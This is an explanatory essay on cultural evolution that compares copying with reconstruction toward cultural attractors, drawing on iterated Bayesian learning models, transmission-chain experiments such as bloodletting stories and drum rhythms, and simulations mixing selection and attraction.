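In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derive the lean from what learners expect. They model a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person's speech. The learners follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from evidence. Each begins with a *prior*, the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for her to adopt, including the limits of her memory and what she has learned about other subjects, so it need not be innate.

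The model applies to customs as well as languages. Suppose a village shares out meat after a hunt, and the largest portion goes either to the hunter or to the eldest person present. A girl has to work out the rule from seeing one hunt. Her prior is 0.7 for the hunter rule and 0.3 for the eldest rule. She knows that whoever divides the meat departs from his own rule 10% of the time.

If she sees the hunter get the most, the probability of the hunter rule becomes

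(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63/0.66 ≈ 0.955

If she sees the eldest get the most, it becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07/0.34 ≈ 0.206

Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who *sample*, adopting each rule with the probability they now give it. A girl who has seen the hunter get the most meat has a 95.5% chance of adopting the hunter rule. She later divides the meat herself while one member of the next generation watches.

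A learner whose teacher follows the hunter rule will adopt that rule with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.880. If her teacher follows the eldest rule, the probability is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281. So if p is the probability that one generation follows the hunter rule, the probability for the next is

p′ = 0.880p + 0.281(1 − p)

If the first teacher follows the eldest rule, the probability of the hunter rule is 0.28 after one generation, 0.45 after two, 0.55 after three and almost exactly 0.70 after ten. If the first teacher follows the hunter rule, the probability falls from 1 to 0.88, 0.81 and 0.76 over the first three generations. In both cases it approaches 0.70, which is the prior.

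To see why, suppose that 70% of teachers follow the hunter rule. Then 66% of learners will see the hunter get the most and 34% will see the eldest get the most. The share of learners who adopt the hunter rule is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70. On average, the evidence matches what the learners expected, so on average it doesn't change their beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same is true for any number of hypotheses and any amount of evidence. The first teacher influences the chain only once, but the prior influences every learner.

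An individual chain keeps switching between the two rules, following the hunter rule for about eight generations on average and then the eldest rule for three or four. In a large population of such learners, though, the share who follow the hunter rule stays at 70%, so the trait is stable at the population level.

Henrich and Boyd's equation for copying with errors has the same form, except that it converges on an even split, as this chain would if the learners had no preference between the rules. So whether errors destroy or maintain a tradition depends on whether it matches an expectation that learners share.

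Even if nobody makes mistakes, the chain moves toward the prior as long as the evidence is sometimes ambiguous. Suppose everyone follows their rule perfectly, but in half of the hunts the hunter is also the eldest person present. A learner who sees one of these hunts can't tell which rule people are following, so she falls back on her prior. The chain still ends at 0.7. It stays at its starting point only if people never make mistakes and the evidence always distinguishes the two rules.

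### More evidence and likelier choices

If learners sample, seeing more hunts slows the chain but doesn't change where it ends. With one hunt per learner, the distance to the prior halves about every 1.4 generations. With five hunts, halving takes about 20 generations, and with ten, about 320. At 25 years to a generation, 320 generations is 8,000 years, longer than recorded history. So a rule that children would not have guessed could last in a village for as long as any historian could check, and the copying account would describe it well. The convergence that Griffiths and Kalish prove matters in practice mainly where learners have little or ambiguous evidence.

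Other learners may always choose the most likely hypothesis. In the example, such a learner follows what she sees, because one observation outweighs her prior. She is wrong 10% of the time whichever rule her teacher follows, so the chain settles at 0.5 and the prior has no effect. But if people departed from their rule 35% of the time, one observation would not outweigh the prior. Every learner would then adopt the hunter rule, and the chain would settle at 1.

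These learners can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose again that people depart from their rule 10% of the time and that half of the hunts fit both rules. After an ambiguous hunt, every learner picks the rule she already favours, so in the long run 92% of learners in the chain choose the hunter rule. The result is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, whether learners initially think the hunter rule 51% likely or 89% likely. Seeing more hunts weakens the effect, and with three per learner instead of one, the figure falls to 84%.

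*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* reports that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal features of language. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* infers from this that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly languages reflect it. So a researcher who finds the same custom nearly everywhere can't conclude that human minds strongly favour it.

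It is unclear which kind of learner people resemble. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that in other tasks people often choose options in proportion to their probability, as samplers do, but note that researchers had not studied this in depth for language. Their model also assumes that all learners have the same prior and learn in the same way, and that nobody prefers to learn from successful people. If one generation grew up with different expectations from the last, the chain would start moving toward a different outcome.

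### Do attractors explain anything?

Several critics have called this theory circular. If a custom counts as an attractor because it is common and stable, calling it an attractor does not explain why it is common and stable.

Sperber's school accepts that point. Claidière and colleagues write that attractors and attraction are statistical notions, which "do not provide explanations of cultural phenomena". Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare an attractor to life expectancy, which summarizes many deaths but doesn't cause them. The explanation must come from the factors of attraction. They add that philosophers once made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest", and biologists answer it by showing why a particular characteristic helps an animal in particular conditions.

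This reply is most convincing when a researcher identifies the factor before looking at the outcome, as Morin did with portraits. People find direct eye contact especially striking, so he expected portraits with a direct gaze to become more common where custom left painters free to choose. He found a gradual trend of this kind in both Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues also discuss the belief that genetically modified food is dangerous. One proposal is that the belief lasts because genetic modification conflicts with people's intuition that each living thing has a fixed essence. They acknowledge that this explanation came after the fact and needs further tests. Similarly, researchers can't infer a prior from a tradition's form and then use it to explain that form. They have to measure the prior in another way, for instance with laboratory chains of learners.

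A different problem, Buskell argues, is that researchers have used "attractor" in four senses. It can mean a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which versions cluster, a version that is becoming more common, or the equilibrium at which a population settles. These coincide if attraction is the only process at work, and he suspects this is why researchers overlooked the ambiguity. They no longer coincide in simulations where learners also prefer to learn from some individuals over others.

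In the matrix for "data", the two senses of "attractor" can pick out different pronunciations. People change "dar-ta" to "day-ta" 40 times as readily as the reverse, so "day-ta" is the attractor in the first sense. But Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. By that definition, "dar-ta" would be the attractor in a community where everyone began by saying "day-ta", because its share would rise from nothing to 14%. If listeners admired the people who said "dar-ta", so that each utterance of it produced ten more instead of five, its share would settle at about 56%. Most people would then say "dar-ta", although those who changed their pronunciation would still mostly change it to "day-ta".

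From here on, "attractor" means a form toward which successive reconstructions tend to converge. This is closest to the first of Buskell's senses. An attractor need not be the most common form, and a form that is not an attractor can still be common for centuries.

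## What experiments show about copying and reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett passed stories along chains of people half a century before Boyd and Richerson published their models. He credited the idea to his friend, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had suggested using Russian Scandal, the parlour game now usually called Telephone. In Bartlett's experiments, one person read a story and later wrote down what she remembered. The next person read her version and did the same, and so on.

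Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, describe how stories changed in the experiments Bartlett published in 1932. The stories became much shorter and lost many details, until only the gist remained. People also made them more coherent and more like what they already knew. Some of the stories were Native American folk tales, and the English participants left out supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that remembering is mainly reconstruction and seldom exact replication.

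The results favour the reconstruction account, because people's changes tended to go in the same direction. But Bartlett had no measure of what his participants expected apart from the changes themselves, and stories are hard to score objectively. He also reported a chain in which a drawing came to look more and more like an ordinary face. Psychologists who later repeated the procedure found no such tendency, even when they told people to draw a face, and in one of their experiments the drawings became less face-like.

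Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett never held the view, often credited to him by psychologists, that memory always distorts. On his theory, people should recall a story fairly well if it fits what they already know, and he found that folk stories survived better than his other material because people know how such stories usually go. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* tests this idea with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, in which a driver picks up a passenger who turns out to be a ghost. Over five retellings, people preserved it imperfectly, but better than "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that Bartlett had used. They also recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one, so accuracy depends partly on what listeners demand.

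Later chain experiments have mostly agreed with Bartlett's. Mesoudi and Whiten report that stories drift toward gender stereotypes, and that people describe everyday events in increasingly general terms. People also pass on social information more accurately than other information. This last result is compatible with the copying account, because people who reproduce social information correctly and forget the rest are selecting what to pass on without changing it. Evidence for reconstruction has to show that people change what they received, and that they change it in the same direction.

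### Different starting points, same result

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem about chains of learners predicts that the starting point stops mattering after enough generations. In 2007 they tested this with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky on 288 students in Louisiana. Each student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to choose the height of a matching vertical bar. Another bar then showed her the correct height. After 50 of these trials, she chose heights for 50 widths, half of them new to her, without feedback. Her answers became the "correct" heights for the next student, although she didn't know that.

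The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students each, with eight chains for each of four starting patterns. The height initially rose steadily with the width in one set of chains, and in the others it fell steadily, followed a U-shape or was random. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a steadily rising line. Most of the chains that began with random pairs reached it within a few generations, even though those pairs contained no line to copy.

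This is strong evidence for reconstruction, and the argument is not circular, because the researchers had identified the attractor in advance. Earlier experiments had shown that people learn rising straight lines most easily and assume them before they have seen much evidence.

The starting point still mattered in some chains. All eight chains that began with a falling line kept it for at least one generation, and two still had it at the end. The task also made copying difficult, since few people can memorize 50 pairs of lengths. A student who had to learn only two pairs might have passed them on unchanged.

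Researchers have found similar convergence towards forms that exist outside the laboratory. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) showed people examples from invented systems of colour words and asked them to classify other colours. As people learned from one another's classifications, the invented systems became more like those of real languages.

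Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, compared expectations about rhythm across 39 groups in 15 countries, from university students to Indigenous communities. Each person heard a repeating pattern of three clicks with random gaps and tapped along. Their tapping then became the next pattern they had to follow, and this continued for five rounds. In every group, the patterns clustered around rhythms whose gaps form simple ratios, such as 1:1:2. But the groups favoured different simple ratios, often in line with the local music. Some of the expectations that keep a musical tradition stable therefore seem to come from the tradition itself.

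*Music Evolution in the Laboratory* describes an experiment in which, unlike in the previous one, rhythms passed from person to person. The first drummer in each chain tried to reproduce 32 random patterns, and each later drummer tried to reproduce the previous drummer's attempts. After eight generations, the patterns were easier to learn and had moved toward simple ratios. According to *Musical evolution in the lab exhibits rhythmic universals*, the patterns had acquired all six of the statistical features that researchers have found across the world's music, yet each chain also had a distinctive style. Shared expectations can explain the common features but not the differences between chains, which probably depended on early accidents that later drummers preserved.

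### Bloodletting

For more than two thousand years, European doctors treated patients by draining some of their blood. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (2015), Miton, Claidière and Mercier consider three explanations for the practice's success: it worked, respected physicians recommended it, or people find the idea naturally appealing.

The researchers began with a database of ethnographic records from around the world. Many unrelated cultures practise bloodletting, for different ailments and in different ways. Western physicians can't have persuaded all of them to adopt it, and if it had spread because it cured something, these cultures should use it for much the same illnesses.

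The researchers then ran three experiments with chains of people in the United States, where bloodletting is not a common treatment. In two of them, stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that lasted best were the most common versions worldwide. The other experiment began with a story about someone who cut himself by accident. As people retold it, the accident could turn into a deliberate treatment.

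The story of the accidental cut is the best evidence for reconstruction, because people added a treatment that was not in the original. The results of the other two experiments could also come from people accurately copying the stories they remember best. One weakness is that many Americans have heard of bloodletting from history lessons or films, so some participants may have recognized an old medical practice rather than found the idea appealing in itself.

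The experiments don't rule out a role for prestige either, because the chains included no famous physicians. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports a separate experiment in which both the storyteller's prestige and the story's content affected what people remembered, and some kinds of content mattered more than prestige.

### Drums that are far apart

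Convergence can also come from outside the mind. In *Motor constraints influence cultural evolution of rhythm* (2020), Miton, Sperber and colleagues tested whether the layout of an instrument could change a rhythm as people passed it on. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account, *The rhythm of change* (2020), 120 people who had never studied music formed chains of six. Each person listened to the previous person's attempt at a rhythm on three drums and tried to reproduce it.

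The researchers arranged three identical drums in four ways. Some players had all three close together, others had them far apart, and others had a mixture of short and long distances. An arm takes longer to reach a distant drum, so a wide gap can lengthen the pause before the next beat. The researchers correctly predicted how the rhythm would change under each arrangement. Some rhythms became more complex, although people in chain experiments generally simplify things.

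The sample was small, with an average of five chains per arrangement. Still, random copying errors would not have made the rhythms change in a different, predictable way for each arrangement. The experiment supports the idea of convergent transformation, but it doesn't show that the drummers were rebuilding the rhythm from their expectations. They may have tried to copy it exactly but couldn't move their arms fast enough. Faithful imitators would probably also change a rhythm if their drums were far apart.

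### Copying useless actions

The strongest experimental evidence for copying comes from *overimitation*, in which people reproduce actions that don't help achieve the goal. In a typical experiment, an adult shows a child how to get a toy out of a box and includes a pointless step, such as tapping the lid with a stick. Young children often tap the lid too. A child who was reconstructing the method from its purpose would have left that step out.

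*Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* reports four experiments on adults, who also overimitated in the basic version of the task. They still did so when the researchers reduced the pressure of being judged, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the experimenter, and even when they were short of time and could earn money by being quick. However, fewer than half overimitated when they believed that the demonstrator was just another participant.

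So adults will copy useless details even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, but are less likely to do so if they have no reason to think the demonstrator knows better. This fits Heyes's example of the novice boat-builder, but also a reconstructive explanation, since a learner might infer that an expert would not include a step without a reason. Under either explanation the useless step is passed on, so overimitation could preserve an arbitrary custom that nobody would have invented independently.

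Other experiments measure how accurately people copy when copying accurately is their only task. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, describe chains in which people resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's. People can't see size differences of less than about 3%, so the experiment's model assumes that each copy is off by a random amount up to that limit. The sizes in different chains should then drift apart, and they did, at roughly the predicted rate. When people made clay figurines, their errors were larger, up to about 8% for experts and 15% for beginners.

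Small copying errors accumulate. If each copy differs in size from the one before it by a random amount of up to 3% in either direction, the typical difference from the original is about 5% after ten copies and 17% after a hundred. To keep a handaxe the same size for centuries, people would need something besides careful copying, such as a standard to measure against or a size that is comfortable to hold.

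Derex and colleagues also review experiments in which chains of people improve paper aeroplanes, baskets and solutions to puzzles. Improvements accumulate more easily when people can teach or talk to one another, as one would expect from the models of Lewis and Laland and others. Designs can improve even when people don't understand why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones.

### Ignoring useful advice

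People can copy even useless actions, yet they often make too little use of good information from others. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed experiments in which adults could combine their own information with what they learned from others. Participants gave too little weight to other people's information in 45 studies and too much in only four.

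Many of the experiments tested how people take advice. Suppose a participant guesses that Mount Everest is 8,000 metres high and then learns that another participant guessed 9,000. If she has no reason to think that either of them knows more, her best second guess is the average, 8,500, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If she moves only to 8,300, the weight is 0.3. The review includes 40 such experiments, and in every one the weight was below 0.5 in at least one condition, usually the standard one.

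People also pass up useful information from others even when they could earn money by using it. In one experiment, participants had to choose between two options, one of which paid better on average. They saw the majority choice of another group, whose members had been told their results, but 12 of the 40 participants ignored it completely. In another experiment, 20 of 55 participants never looked at other people's choices, although looking was free and would have helped them. In other experiments, people designed virtual arrowheads and tested them in simulated hunts. When they had to choose between seeing their own results and seeing other people's designs, they preferred their own results, even though the designs were more useful.

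General stubbornness doesn't explain this, because the same people responded well to feedback on their own choices. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation. Acerbi points out in *Unxeroxing culture* that many of these researchers expected participants to copy and were studying something else. However, the review doesn't statistically analyze effect sizes, and researchers disagree about how much weight people should give to others' advice. For example, someone who believes she is better informed than most people can reasonably discount their advice.

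Given these findings, a tradition that depends on conformity could be more fragile than Henrich and Boyd's conformity model implies, because every learner in the model follows the majority. In their example with ten people observed and an error rate of 0.2, a small lead for one variant grows by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. If 30% of learners ignore the majority, as in the first of the choice experiments, and split evenly between the variants, the factor falls to just over 1. If 36% ignore it, the share who refused to look, the factor falls below 1 and the lead disappears. However, people may well pay more attention to others when a custom is arbitrary and they have no evidence of their own.

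### Why both findings can be true

People overimitate and neglect advice in different situations. A person who watches someone open an unfamiliar box usually has no opinion about how to open it, so she can copy without abandoning one. Morin and colleagues, by contrast, selected studies in which other people's information conflicted with something the participant already believed or had found out. A village child learning to cook is like the person watching the box, while an experienced cook who hears about a rival method is like the participants in those studies.

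People in both kinds of experiment were also reluctant to defer to someone who seemed to know no more than they did. Most advisers in the review's experiments were ordinary fellow participants, and adults overimitated least when they thought the demonstrator was a fellow participant too.

How often people adopt a trait is also separate from how accurately they reproduce it. Someone might reject nine recipes out of ten and follow the tenth exactly. The review is mainly evidence about whether people adopt what others offer, while overimitation is evidence about how accurately they reproduce it.

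Acerbi is puzzled that humans depend on accumulated culture for almost everything, from vaccines to lasagne, yet seem to copy one another rather little. He proposes that interactions other than copying also produce and stabilize culture. The experiments make this plausible but don't show that it is necessary, because a person who gives advice a weight of 0.3 is still learning from others. Even so small a weight may be enough for her to end up believing something that her parents, neighbours and friends all tell her.

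### Both processes in one performance

Copying and reconstruction give much the same result near an attractor. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (Strachan, Curioni and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate them. A guitarist played a 12-note tune on four drum pads under three sets of instructions. When practising, he played it plainly. When performing for an audience that would judge his style, he exaggerated the contrast between long and short pauses. When demonstrating the tune for a learner, he drew out the long pauses and slowed the whole piece.

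The researchers then taught the tune to 32 non-musicians. Everyone watched the plain version twice. Half then learned from the performance and half from the demonstration, until they could play the right notes ten times in a row. Nobody told them to copy the timing. Someone who copied would reproduce the exaggerations, whereas someone who worked out how the tune was meant to sound would return to the plain version.

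The learners did both. People who learned from the slow demonstration copied its tempo. Inexperience alone doesn't explain their slow playing, because people who learned from the faster performance matched its tempo about as well. But in both groups, the rhythm (the relative lengths of the pauses) was closer to the guitarist's plain version than to the version they learned from.

The same person can therefore copy one feature of an action and reconstruct another. This is a good reason to distrust general claims that people copy or that they reconstruct. Claims about fidelity similarly mean little without a stated level of description.

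The evidence about rhythm is weaker than the evidence about tempo. The learners had seen the plain version, so they might have remembered it. Strachan and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who needed more exposure to the exaggerated version did not end up closer to it. Beginners might also have found the exaggerated pauses hard to reproduce, and so sounded plainer without working out what the guitarist intended. Among those who learned from the demonstration, scores fell roughly into two clusters, so some people may have copied the rhythm while others reconstructed it.

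### From short chains to long traditions

Many of the chains in these experiments had fewer than ten people, and most participants learned from one person in a single session. In a village, a child hears a tale many times from several people, who can correct her when she tells it wrongly. Derex and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned better from two demonstrators than from the same demonstrator twice. A simple chain leaves out much of what the copying account relies on, including conformity, the choice of whom to learn from, and rules that punish deviation. It can show that people tend to change a story in a certain direction, but not how strongly a real community would resist the change.

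Short chains can also miss slow changes. Suppose each person moves a tradition 1% of the remaining distance toward an attractor. Nine people would move it about 9% of the way, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise, but a hundred would move it 63%. A tradition that looks stable in a laboratory chain might therefore be unstable over centuries.

Laboratory conditions can also make culture look weaker than it is. Derex and colleagues gave 570 people a task in which they could combine items to make better ones. People who worked alone in four 25-minute sessions on different days did better than chains of four people who had 25 minutes each. This doesn't show that culture is useless, since no one could invent modern medicine alone, however long they worked. Derex and colleagues think that experiments can't test whether culture can produce more than one person could achieve in a lifetime.

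Experiments are most informative about long traditions when researchers compare them with independent records, as they have done for colour words, rhythm and bloodletting. Even when the results match the records, they don't show how much of a tradition's survival the attractor explains. Americans in the 2010s still remembered stories about bloodletting unusually well and, when retelling a story, sometimes turned an accidental cut into a cure. Yet doctors had largely abandoned bloodletting by the end of the nineteenth century, after studies began to show that it harmed patients. The idea evidently remained attractive, but that was not enough to sustain the practice.

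## What happens when selection and attraction act together

With bloodletting, what people found natural eventually conflicted with their trust in doctors, and the trust prevailed. Henrich and Boyd built the first formal model in which attraction and selection act on the same trait. They found that weak selection decides the final outcome however strong the attraction is, which surprised Sperber's school.

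### Strong attractors, weak selection

One of their examples is the contract between an Illinois landowner and the farmer who works the land for a share of the crop. The two could divide the crop in any proportion, but the great majority of these contracts split it either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. Simple ratios are easier to remember than, say, 1.38 to 3.13, so both contracts may be attractors. Let x be a person's idea of a fair contract, with 0 for the equal split and 1 for two to one.

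Each learner observes one other person, infers that person's x, and adjusts the inferred value toward one of two attractors, 0 and 1. She moves it a fraction β of the way to 0 if it is below a boundary m, or the same fraction of the way to 1 if it is above m. Learners also slightly prefer to learn from people with a higher x, perhaps because those people are more successful. The chance of learning from someone is proportional to w = 1 + sx, where s is the strength of selection.

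To follow the average of x, Henrich and Boyd use the *Price equation*:

w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

The left side is the change in the average idea, multiplied by the average of w. The first term on the right measures selection. It is the covariance between a person's idea and her chance of having learners, and it is positive if people with a higher x attract more learners. The second term measures attraction. It is the average adjustment that learners make, counting popular teachers more heavily. The equation holds whether or not learning is accurate, and whether traits come in separate types or vary by degree.

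Suppose three people hold the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and m = 0.6. The selection term is then 0.003 and the attraction term is −0.084. Attraction has nearly thirty times the effect, so the average falls from 0.50 to about 0.42 even though selection favours higher values.

But attraction soon runs out of work. Each round of learning halves the distance to the nearer attractor, so the population quickly splits into two camps. A learner who observes someone at 0 then infers 0, and one who observes someone at 1 infers 1. Nobody adjusts anything, the attraction term is zero, and only selection still changes the average. If p is the share of people at 1, it grows in each round by

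Δp = s p(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

This is the standard equation for competition between two discrete types that people copy perfectly.

Henrich and Boyd checked this with a simulation of 200 people, using the same values of β, s and m. The starting ideas were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 60% of people began on the side of the equal split. The camps formed within a few rounds, and then the two-to-one camp grew. According to the equation, that camp should pass half of the population after about nine rounds and 99% after about a hundred. Single runs deviated from the equation somewhat by chance, but the average of ten runs followed it closely.

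In this model, a stronger pull makes the camps form sooner but doesn't help either one win. Henrich and Boyd conclude that the stronger the attractors are, the better a model with discrete traits works. They offer this as a reply to Sperber and his colleagues, who argue for attractors but had rejected discrete models because real ideas vary continuously.

In a small population, though, chance can eliminate the favoured camp, particularly if selection is very weak or few people start on its side of the boundary. With 20 people instead of 200, the equal split has about a 36% chance of taking over, according to a standard approximation from genetics. Even among 200 people, if only one person starts on the favoured side, their idea would die out about nine times in ten. Acerbi and Mesoudi's claim that a single person is enough to bring the whole population to that side is therefore true only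 if we ignore chance.

The Illinois contracts don't quite fit the model. Some communities use one contract and some the other, and contracts vary little within a community even where land quality varies a lot. If selection favoured the two-to-one contract everywhere, every community should be moving toward it. Conformity might explain why they aren't, or the more profitable contract might differ from place to place.

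### If learners can change camps

In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) reply that the result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe two assumptions that Claidière and Sperber reject.

Learners may prefer people who are already at an attractor, but Henrich and Boyd also give an example in which they don't. People may regard the moon as a conscious being or as a big rock, and these two views are attractors. Mixed views, such as that gravity moves the moon but its colour shows its mood, are harder to maintain. Suppose a society particularly admires people with mixed views. Learners will seek them out as teachers but still turn what they hear into one of the purer views. The mixed view therefore disappears and the population ends up at an attractor, but admiration affects which one.

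Henrich and Boyd's other, more important assumption is that a learner always ends up on the same side of the boundary as their teacher. Claidière and Sperber instead treat attraction as probabilistic. In their example, people who have never smoked pick up the habit from a light smoker and then settle at either no cigarettes or about 25 a day, so two people who copy the same smoker can end up at different attractors.

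For example, people at 1 might keep their 5% advantage while 1% of those who learn from them end up at 0 and 0.2% of those who learn from people at 0 end up at 1. The share at 1 then settles at 80%. If both rates are ten times higher, at 10% and 2%, it settles at 23%. Without selection, it would settle at 17% in both cases, because learners are five times as likely to move from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1.

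| Learners who cross from 1 to 0 | Learners who cross from 0 to 1 | Final share at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 10% | 2% | 23% |

The two sides get different results because Henrich and Boyd set the chance of crossing the boundary to zero. If nobody crosses, the effect of even a tiny preference can accumulate indefinitely, but if people do cross, selection has to move them back faster than attraction moves them away. Henrich and Boyd's own equation for copying errors also limits selection in this way, since an error rate of 0.2 left a trait with a 1% advantage at barely more than half of the population.

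Their first model is therefore a good approximation when crossings are rare relative to the strength of selection. That may well be the case for farm contracts, since a farmer is unlikely to mistake an equal split for a two-to-one split. It is less plausible for a rumour or a half-remembered story. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's version more convincing, but they think neither side can settle the matter with models, because each can choose assumptions that favour its own view.

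### Stability from attraction alone

*Culture without copying or selection* reports three simulations that remove selection altogether. Each cultural item, such as an arrowhead, is a point in a square. Its two coordinates, which run from −1 to 1, represent features such as length and width. In every round, 100 new items replace the old ones, and each new item is a modified version of an old one.

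The researchers varied how new items differ from old ones. Under random transformation, which represents copying with undirected errors, an item moves in any direction, up to a maximum distance of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Under convergent transformation, an item tends to move toward the centre of the square, by anything from zero to twice its distance from the centre. It can therefore overshoot, and it sometimes moves the wrong way. They also varied which old item a new one starts from, using either a random old item or, to represent selection, whichever of two random old items was closer to the centre.

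In the first simulation, convergent transformation produced a stable population without any selection. The items gathered at the centre and stayed there. Accurate copying produced long-term stability only with selection. Without it, the population hardly moved from one round to the next, but small errors added up and its average position wandered over thousands of rounds, even when no single error exceeded 0.01.

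This is a proof of concept, as the researchers acknowledge, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Convergent changes get smaller as items get closer to the centre, so an item at the exact centre reproduces perfectly. A supporter of the copying account could say that the items there are being copied. The researchers answer that others usually model copying as equally accurate for any form, with small errors in random directions, whereas here accuracy depends on the form and changes can be large and directed.

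The second simulation mixed convergent and random transformation, with no selection. An item at a distance d from the centre, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a probability of 1 − d^α of changing convergently, and otherwise changed at random. With α at 0.1, the chance of a convergent change is only 7% for an item halfway out, but 37% for one at a hundredth of the full distance. The population still settled at the centre, even when random errors could be as large as 0.5.

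Smaller copying errors made convergent changes more frequent, because an item that had come near the centre was more likely to stay there. Accurate copying therefore stabilized the population around a point determined by attraction, rather than keeping items wherever they happened to be. This result depends on letting attraction act at every distance from the centre. If convergent changes never happened far from the centre, accurate copying could keep distant items where they were for a very long time.

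### Telling the processes apart

If both processes can make a tradition stable, its stability isn't evidence for one over the other. In the third simulation, the researchers looked for differences in how the two processes reach stability. They placed all the items close together near one corner of the square, then ran one version with selection and random errors and another with convergent transformation and no selection, using populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

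Under selection, new items always differed from their sources by about the same amount, and the population moved toward the centre in small steps. Under convergent transformation, new items differed greatly from their sources at first and hardly at all later, so the population jumped to the centre and stayed there. Experiments on the evolution of language show the second pattern. Learners change an unstructured language a lot at first, but reproduce it much more accurately once it has some structure.

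Population size also helped distinguish selection from convergent transformation. Larger populations settled sooner under selection, because they were more likely to contain an item close to the centre for others to start from, but size made no difference under convergent transformation. A tradition that changes in the same way in small and large groups therefore probably does not depend on learners finding the best example. Henrich's explanation of the technology lost in Tasmania relies on a population-size effect like the one seen under selection.

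Both clues require a record of the tradition while it was still changing, and the first is more informative when the change was sudden. Selection with random errors can't easily produce a sudden jump followed by stability, because errors large enough for the jump would also keep the population from settling. But gradual change doesn't rule out attraction, since a series of small convergent changes would also look gradual. Morin accepts that either process could have produced the gradual trend he found in portraits. Painters might have copied the most successful portraits, or each might have made the gaze a little more direct than their elders had.

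### Accuracy and the strength of attractors

Miśta (2018), in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors*, varied transmission accuracy and attractor strength separately to test how accurate transmission has to be for attractors to work. The simulation has 1,000 items in a square ten units wide, with two attractors. In each round, every item produces five variants at random positions around it, and one of them survives. Variants closer to an attractor are more likely to survive, and an exponent, a, sets how much closeness matters. One interpretation is that a person hears or tells several versions of a story and remembers the most attractive one.

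Miśta tested three levels of accuracy. A variant differs from its source by 0.01 to 0.75 units at the most accurate level, by 0.01 to 2.25 at the next, and by at least 1.25 at the least accurate. The table gives the typical share of items within one unit of an attractor over 1,000 rounds. If the items were scattered evenly over the square, the share would be about 6%.

| Strength of attractors (a) | Changes of 0.01 to 0.75 | Changes of 0.01 to 2.25 | Changes of 1.25 to 2.25 |
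|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| 2 | 82% | 39% | 29% |

More accurate transmission can therefore have the same effect as stronger attraction. Weak attractors with accurate transmission gather 17% of the items, and so do medium-strength attractors with the least accurate transmission. Someone who sees only where the items end up, as archaeologists often do, can't tell the two cases apart. Accuracy also matters more when the attractors are strong.

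Part of the effect comes from the set-up, because when every change is at least 1.25 units, an item exactly on an attractor can't stay within one unit of it. No attractor could therefore keep a population tightly clustered around it. But occasional large errors alone caused most of the drop. At medium strength, allowing them cut the share from 39% to 21%, and ruling out small changes as well lowered it by only four more points, to 17%.

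These results seem to conflict with the example of "dar-ta" and "day-ta", in which better copying slowed the change but didn't alter the final shares. In that example, better copying makes all changes rarer, including those toward an attractor. Miśta reduces only the random scatter and leaves the pull toward the attractors in place, so each step toward an attractor is more likely to last. If people copied perfectly and never adjusted anything, attraction would have no effect. Whether greater fidelity strengthens or weakens an attractor therefore depends on whether it removes people's random mistakes or their reinterpretations.

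### Is attraction only guided variation?

Acerbi and Mesoudi doubt that attraction is a new idea, because Boyd and Richerson had already modelled a similar process, called guided variation. In those models, people choose whom to learn from at random, so there is no selection. But if everyone then changes what they learned in the same direction, for instance by trial and error, the population soon reaches the form they favour. This can happen even if everyone starts with the same version, whereas selection needs different versions to choose from.

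They also object that Claidière and colleagues stretched "attraction" to cover every directed change, including conformity and the imitation of prestigious people. They argue that attraction in this broad sense is just another name for cultural evolution. They accept the narrower sense, in which people transform what they learn, but regard it as identical to guided variation. The Price equation partly supports them, because its second term includes any directed change between teacher and learner, whether the learner experimented, misremembered or corrected a supposed mistake.

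Morin objects to guided variation's assumption that individual learning changes traits and social learning passes them on unchanged, so that the more a person relies on one, the less she relies on the other. He thinks the same mental processes both change traits and preserve them. For example, a person's memory can accurately preserve a familiar kind of legend but badly distort an unfamiliar one.

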